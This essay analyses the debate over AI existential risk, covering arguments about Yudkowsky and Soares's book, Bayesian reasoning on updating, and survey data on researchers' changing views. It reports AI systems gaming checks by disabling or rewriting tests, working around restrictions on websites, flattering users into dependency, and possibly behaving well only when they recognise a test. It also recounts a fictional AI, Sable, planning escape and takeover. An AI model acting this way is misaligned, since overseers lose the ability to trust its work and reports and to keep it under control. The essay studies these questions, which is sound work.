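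The comparison with Stockfish gives good reason to expect people to lose a contest with a superhuman AI, but it assumes there will be a contest. Stockfish's developers built it to beat its opponent, whereas the main dispute about a trained AI is over what it will want. Another user made the related objection that it is much easier to defend the claim that AI will be hard to make safe than the claim in the book's title. An AI might be unsafe without killing everyone, or might strike a deal with people, and ruling out these outcomes requires knowing how the AI works. Sabien answered that he held both claims and saw no conflict between them.

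An unchanged conclusion is weak evidence that someone has ignored the facts. Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if AI is safe as if it is not should lower the estimate only to about 90%. A reader comparing that person's essays from before and after would probably not notice the difference.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

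Collier thought Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depended on a fast takeoff, which their book hardly defends. They argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and that people rarely solve hard technical problems without learning from failures. Collier replied that if AI improves continuously, people can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but that it had spent plenty of time in between.

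Harms answered that the argument does not need a fast takeoff. In the book's story, an AI called Sable cannot improve itself much until after it has taken control from people, and he said Yudkowsky and Soares chose this plot to make that point. He compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where people may already know a lot about spacecraft but get no second attempt if they fail. He therefore considered earlier work on AI useful but not enough. Vaniver (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a LessWrong discussion named after the review, likewise said that Yudkowsky and Soares thought rapid self-improvement likely but not necessary to the argument. Another participant quoted the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI only has to keep getting better until it surpasses people.

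In reply to Harms, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on runaway self-improvement, but she still thought it requires some radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the book's scenario, developers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight, and it forms a plan to escape and take over the world. One of Harms's readers objected that this was not a new kind of behaviour, since recent models had already rewritten tests so that their faulty programs would pass. On this reader's view, Sable is just better able to get around obstacles. Collier answered that if Sable's behaviour is a stronger version of something researchers have already seen, studying the earlier cases should help them contain it.

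Collier's answer is persuasive against the claim that disaster is certain. A student pilot makes only one first solo landing, and it may be fatal, but the odds depend greatly on how many hours the student has practised and how closely the practice resembled a solo landing. Harms admitted that he didn't know how similar the first dangerous AI would be to its predecessors. It might be the first to put serious effort into scheming, because weaker systems would gain nothing by it. That uncertainty is a reason to worry, but it is hard to reconcile with near-certainty of disaster. Harms said that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

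Collier said she would have agreed with a book arguing that building superintelligence brings an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She doubted that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world, and the biologists she had spoken to thought the bioengineering in AI takeover stories would need many slow experiments. Much of her disagreement with MIRI was therefore about whether the risk was high or overwhelming, which matters for policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which is easier to justify if safety research on today's models can't succeed in time.

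### Barnett's dilemma

In 2025 Barnett raised a different problem, during a discussion of how well a nineteenth-century text had anticipated modern fears about AI. He argued that if people could make the core case for expecting disaster in the nineteenth century, then technical facts about deep learning cannot be its main support, but if those facts are its main support, then the early arguments were not enough to justify thinking disaster likely. He was talking about people who put the chance above 50%, and he agreed that little evidence is needed to think disaster possible.

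Others replied that early arguments and later evidence can support the same conclusion. Leonardo da Vinci didn't understand aerodynamics but believed that people could build flying machines, while the Wright brothers' confidence in their own machine rested on technical knowledge. One participant thought that a nineteenth-century reader could reasonably have put the risk at more than 5%, and that details of machine learning could then move the estimate above or below 50%. Another said that people can believe the label on a bottle of poison without knowing how the poison works.

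In Barnett's example, someone's probability of an AI disaster rises from 5% to 95%, which moves the odds from 1:19 to 19:1. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from deep learning must then be 361 times as likely if AI is headed for disaster as if it isn't. If that evidence came in independent pieces, each twice as likely if disaster is coming, the person would need between eight and nine of them. Someone who started at 50% would need evidence only 19 times as likely. To answer Barnett's dilemma, people therefore need to say how much of their confidence comes from their starting view and how much from deep learning, more than they need to choose between the two.

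MIRI's public statements complicate this. The announcement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* referred to "anything remotely like current techniques", which Barnett took as a sign that deep learning was central to the authors' confidence. Sabien said deep learning was not the crux. Barnett also thought Yudkowsky began arguing explicitly for a high probability of disaster only around the time deep learning emerged. If so, Yudkowsky updated towards greater danger, and Collier was wrong to say his conclusion had not changed.

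Another participant suggested a simpler explanation, that people became more worried because they expected AGI sooner. Barnett answered that anyone who had always expected AGI eventually should not raise their estimate of the risk merely because AGI was getting closer. That is true of the chance that AGI ever causes a disaster, unless less time to prepare makes one more likely. MIRI thought that it did, because MIRI expected alignment to take a long time.

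### Opacity and human text

Nobody fully understands how language models work, which is bad news for safety. They also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which Collier considered good news because it contains human values and ways of thinking. The easiest way to test Collier's charge that the book is "selectively permeable to evidence" is to ask whether someone can count the first fact as evidence of danger and the second as no evidence at all.

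Only by being certain that human text has no effect on what an AI ends up caring about. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60% for AI that people build from parts they understand. For an opaque network, she thinks it is 80% if human text does not affect what the network cares about, and 40% if it does. She puts the chance that it does at only 25%. Her estimate for a language model should then be:

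0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

She can be more worried about language models than about hand-built AI, as Sabien said MIRI was, without contradicting herself. But she should still lower her estimate from 80% to 70% because of the human text. She could keep it at 80% only if she saw no chance that the text matters.

To explain why he kept that chance low, Soares imagined an AI trained on a detailed record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it thinks just as he did. It might then notice, as von Neumann would have in its place, that it was not human, and start asking what it wanted for itself. Human habits of thought could lead to different behaviour in something with different motives. The example shows that an AI could learn to think like a person without acquiring a person's goals, but such learning might still make humane goals more likely. Soares allowed that the AI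 might find some overlap between its own motives and people's.

Training methods have also changed. Vaniver recalled that people were once excited by an advanced kind of AI that did not rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train the best language models, so human text determines less of the models' behaviour than it did in 2020. Someone who found language models reassuring because they learned from people should now be less reassured. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's dilemma had updated this way, becoming somewhat more optimistic because of language models and then somewhat more concerned as developers began training them with rewards on long tasks.

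The same test applies to optimists. Belrose and Pope treat developers' access to the weights as good news, but they also have to allow for the chance that researchers will remain unable to tell what goals those weights give a network. Backpropagation can improve whatever developers measure. If they cannot measure a network's goals, they can only train its behaviour and hope the right goals follow.

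### How models behaved in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, both sides could cite new AI behaviour as evidence. Collier observed that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility was extremely rare. The best-known exception was Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, which sent a journalist angry, jealous messages in 2023. Developers had since learned to prevent most such behaviour. When chatbots did harm users, for example by flattering them into dependency, the motive was familiar, since flattery keeps people using the product.

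Harms doubted that anyone knew Sydney's motives, or that it had any. He also said developers had not solved alignment even for current models, which sometimes encouraged users' delusions or quietly disabled the tests that their code was supposed to pass. Sabien thought MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and goals that only roughly match what people want were coming true.

The incidents of 2026 were more serious, and some involved agents breaking into other companies' systems. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it could have stopped. The company described the effects as minimal. This behaviour counts against the more optimistic reading of Barnett's argument. An AI that disables a test has followed its instructions literally without achieving their purpose,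 much like Mickey's broom. Barnett had said only that models *usually* follow people's intentions, which remains true, but the exceptions resemble the failure he thought no longer applied.

However, they do not look like failures of understanding. A model that can explain why nobody should disable a test, and disables it anyway, is closer to the AI that Soares described, which knows what people want and does something else. It is also a little like a student who cheats in an exam, so Collier could reply that the motive is recognisably human. On both accounts, a system trained to succeed will sometimes value success above the rules.

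Soares's argument about squirrels limits what MIRI can conclude from such incidents. If a weak AI is equally likely to behave well whether or not disaster is coming, then it is also equally likely to behave badly, because the two probabilities add up to 100% in each case. Nobody can consistently count bad behaviour as confirmation while dismissing good behaviour as no evidence. Bad behaviour can still be the stronger evidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of seriously misbehaving in a test if AI is headed for catastrophe and a 5% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out thinking catastrophe is 20% likely should raise that estimate to 50% if the model misbehaves, but lower it only to about 17% if it behaves well.

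But a long record of good behaviour is stronger evidence than a single good result. In this example, if the tests are independent, four good results in a row would lower the estimate to about 11%. The true effect is probably smaller, because tests of similar models are rarely independent and a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. MIRI can reasonably give such a record less weight, but it cannot ignore it entirely while citing the failures.

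The failures are also not particularly strong evidence for MIRI's views over those of other people who worry about AI. Paul Christiano and his co-authors on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also expected systems to game their rewards, and they generally thought disaster much less likely than Yudkowsky does. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are a good reason to take misalignment more seriously than Belrose and Pope did in 2023, but they do little to show whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 95%, because people at both ends of that range had predicted such failures.

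## What surveys show about changed minds and new entrants

The public changes of mind by Hinton and Bengio, and the arguments between MIRI and its critics, involve a few dozen people, too few to show how opinion moved in a field of many thousands. Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people, though they rarely include the same person twice. Between 2016 and 2023, the typical machine learning researcher's estimate of the danger hardly changed. The date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved about 14 years earlier, with almost all of that change between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023.

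### Surveys from before deep learning took over

Some computer scientists worried about AI before there were organisations devoted to its risks. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

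Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed attendees at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and published the results in 2011. The 21 respondents filled in paper forms that were not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. The typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of passing for human in conversation by 2040 and of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. These answers are about dates, and they come from people who chose to attend a conference on building such machines.

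In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, just as deep learning was breaking through. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

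That average depends on who replied. People at the general intelligence conferences gave 24% and people at a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 18%, but the most-cited AI researchers gave 8% and members of a Greek AI association gave 6%. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and without them the average would have been about 7%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes a similar complaint about the dates, that people who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early.

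Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose several, and about 42% chose cognitive architectures, 40% neural networks and 21% systems based on logic. In 2013, these choices had no relevant correlation with how soon respondents expected human-level AI or how dangerous they thought it would be.

This is the most direct survey evidence that views on risk did not depend on the method, but a correlation could miss views that did. If the field had equal numbers of researchers like the hypothetical Ben, who feared hand-built AI more, and Carla, who feared trained AI more, their views would cancel out.

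### Four surveys of machine learning researchers

From 2016 onwards, researchers surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, mainly NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey included 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Almost all the questions in the 2022 survey were identical to those in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), added four publication venues. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a survey in 2019 that reworded some of the 2016 questions, and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

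| Survey | People invited | Replies | Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (22%) | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% |

AI Impacts defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues' main definition was easier to meet, because it required machines to beat the typical paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The last column for all four surveys comes from a question like Müller and Bostrom's, with five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

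AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

The wording of a question can affect the answers more than the year it is asked. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

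Dates are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2023, people asked to name the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities for set years gave answers that implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues got a date of 2047 when they asked about the automation of all tasks and 2116 when they asked about all occupations, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

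Some researchers object to the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called Müller and Bostrom's earlier questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

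If many people refuse for this reason, the results will exaggerate the field's concern. Respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%. If the 85% who did not reply would have averaged 2%, the mean for the whole field would be about 3%. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by describing the survey only vaguely in their invitations and paying people to take part. They also looked for signs that unusual people had replied, and found none that would change the results much.

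### Dates moved and danger did not

Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Estimates of extinction risk barely changed. The mean estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause extinction was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. For extinction caused by loss of control, the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only 149 people answered the question about AI advances in 2022, so sampling error could hide a real change of up to about four points in either direction.

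On the five-outcome question, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These answers suggest that researchers became less worried after GPT-4, whereas answers to the other questions suggest no change. Neither result supports the idea that the typical researcher became more worried, as Hinton and Bengio did.

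Researchers seem to have revised their general expectations about AI's progress much more than their forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry. For 32 narrower milestones that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

The five-outcome question required respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, so expecting it sooner alone gave them little reason to change their answers. Barnett made a similar argument about AGI.

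### Asking the same people twice

These comparisons use different groups of people, so however large the samples, they can't distinguish people changing their minds from new people entering the field with different views. The average answer could stay at 5% even if veterans raised theirs to 8%, provided an equal number of newcomers answered 2%.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best data on individual machine learning researchers. In 2019 they wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. They could match 49 of the replies to earlier date forecasts. As a group, these 49 people had moved the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance from 2062 to 2076, even though language models and game-playing systems had improved a great deal in the meantime.

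Chance could easily produce a shift of that size in such a small group, and the group's two halves moved in opposite directions. Forecasts moved later among the 22 people who gave probabilities for set years, whose median probability within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. They moved earlier among the other 27, who gave years for set probabilities and whose median for a 50% chance went from 47 years away to 40.

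Answers from 68 people about whether human-level AI would be good or bad could be matched across the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Each person's answers were converted into a score between 2, for certainty of an extremely good outcome, and −2, for certainty of an extremely bad one. The average barely changed over three eventful years for deep learning, from 0.48 in 2016 to 0.47 in 2019. However, someone who splits their probability evenly between the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes scores 0, as does someone who is sure that AI will make no difference. A person could therefore become more afraid of extinction and more hopeful about everything else without their score changing.

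The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has followed a fixed panel since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 by the same 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting near-term events). They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, newcomers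 could not have caused the rise.

Individual answers moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Much of this movement may be temporary, like the fluctuation Kiley and Vaisey found in ordinary people's opinions. The panel's answers are also weak evidence about views on danger, since AI could matter as much as agriculture without killing anyone.

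They also do not reflect the most recent evidence. In the same survey, the median expert's date for AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all non-physical work was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026. The experts in the second group have good reason to bring their dates forward, though they may not have done so.

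People who forecast AI in public change their forecasts more often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named forecasters and finds that in 2023 and 2024 they moved their AGI dates earlier. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, and everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. These forecasters respond to events, but they publish forecasts because they follow AI closely, so they are poor evidence about researchers who don't.

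### How much newcomers could explain

Machine learning has grown so fast that most people in the later surveys could not have been in the first. AI Impacts invited 1,634 authors from the 2015 conferences, and Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 from 2018. AI Impacts randomly divided the 2021 authors between its own survey and another survey, and contacted about 4,271 of its share, which suggests a total of roughly 8,500, a fivefold increase in six years. Even if every 2015 author had published again in 2021, at least 80% of the 2021 authors would have been new to these conferences.

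The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The simplest explanation is that newcomers held much the same opinions as veterans, and that the veterans did not change theirs. Opposite changes could also have cancelled out, but nothing in the repeated interviews suggests this.

The surveys of 2016 and 2019 are the best pair for separating conversion from replacement on danger, because they include the same people. Across all respondents, the average score for the effect of human-level AI rose by 0.09, which means that the field became slightly more optimistic. The 68 repeat respondents moved by −0.006. If all the earlier authors had stayed, newcomers would have made up about 38% of the 2019 authors. Using the formula for conversion and replacement:

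0.09 = 0.62 × (−0.006) + 0.38 × gap

Newcomers alone could explain the whole change if they scored about 0.25 points higher than the original group, on a scale that spans four points. That is entirely plausible, and taken at face value, the figures suggest that none of the change came from people changing their minds. But the margin of error for the 68 repeat respondents is about 0.18 points either way, twice the size of the overall change. The rise across all respondents could itself be due to chance.

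The 2022 and 2023 surveys are the best pair for comparing forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because opinion moved most between them. AI Impacts' combined forecast is an average of individual probabilities, so the same formula applies to the chance of human-level AI by any given year, but here the result is nearly the opposite. In 2022 the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, or about 33% by 2047 if we draw a straight line between those points. In 2023 the chance by 2047 was 50%, a rise of about 17 points in fourteen months.

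The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. In a steadily growing field where half the people arrived within the last five years, about 15% arrived within the last fourteen months. If all of these newcomers had been certain that human-level AI would exist by 2047, they would have raised the average by 0.15 × 67 = 10 points. The other 7 points would have to come from people who were already in the field.

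Real newcomers were far less certain than that. Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on the dates respondents predicted. If newcomers put the chance 10 points higher than veterans did, they would account for 1.5 of the 17 points, or less than a tenth. Nearly all of the shift would then have come from people already in the field who changed their minds.

The main weakness of this estimate is that people who replied in 2023 may have differed from those who replied in 2022 for reasons other than being new. The expansion from two publication venues to six does not seem to be one of those reasons, because respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

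Newcomers also can't explain most of the fall in the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome, from 14% to 9%. If they made up 15% of the field, they would have lowered the mean by only about 2 of those 5 percentage points even if all of them had said 0%. But the fall may not be a real change of opinion, since answers to the direct questions about extinction show no sign of one.

The surveys do not show the pattern Planck's principle predicts, in which older researchers hold out against the new dates. In 2019, neither years since graduation nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI. In 2023, neither citations nor time in the field did. Respondents in universities and companies also gave similar estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5% in both groups.

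The clearest difference was by region. In 2023 people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than others did, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for people from Europe and North America. If the field recruited more people from Asia, it would therefore appear to grow more worried even if no one changed their mind. The effect would be modest, since a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of these researchers would make the average predicted date for human-level AI about a year earlier.

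None of these surveys tracks alignment researchers separately. Their field was still tiny in 2016, when MIRI's research team had about six people, so newcomers must now greatly outnumber veterans. The arrival of newcomers therefore probably explains much more of the change in opinion among alignment researchers than among machine learning researchers, as the history of the arguments between 2018 and 2022 also suggests.

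### Paying people to persuade each other

If people hold different views because they have heard different arguments, a long exchange of arguments should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The organisers rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for forecasting well.

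The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The two groups had hardly converged by the end, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they worked together to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

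Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12%. By Bayes' rule, raising that estimate to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if AI is headed for catastrophe as if it isn't. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together, but even one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

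Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that the main disagreements were about the long-term future of AI and who had the burden of proof. Some of the disagreement was about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A sceptic who thinks the danger is real but centuries away could change their mind quickly if AI kept advancing faster than they expected.

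These experiments suggest that conversation alone rarely changes people's minds about AI risk. Bengio, for example, understood Russell's arguments in 2019 but changed course only after using ChatGPT. The experiments do not show that people refuse to update. Participants in the second one already held strong and opposite views, and most had probably heard the main arguments before. Hearing an argument they had already considered and rejected gave them no new evidence, so it shouldn't have changed their estimates much.

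### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Most AI researchers, unlike those participants, have not spent weeks on the subject. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew ideas from AI safety. About 10% of those invited by email replied. One of the ideas was "instrumental convergence", Omohundro's argument that systems with very different goals would all resist being switched off. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

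People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and they were the most familiar with these ideas and the most concerned.

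The survey included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. Three warned about dangerous technology, including one by Stuart Russell about alignment. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the ordinary article. A short text is a weak test of what a book or a year of reading would do, but if most sceptics merely lacked information, a clear summary from a leading AI researcher should have noticeably moved at least some of them.

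Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think that Yudkowsky exaggerates the risks and still want people to work on them.

Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce general intelligence, which fits the AAAI survey's finding about scaling. Safety researchers agreed much more, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale versus 2.4 for academics. Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about deep learning, as it is in LeCun's case.

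Because the groups' views differ so much, a change in who responds to a survey can also easily look like a change in people's views. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6 out of 5 and academics 3.3. If safety researchers made up twice as large a share of respondents in a later survey, and academics a correspondingly smaller share, the average would fall by about 0.15 points even if everyone in the field gave the same answer as before.
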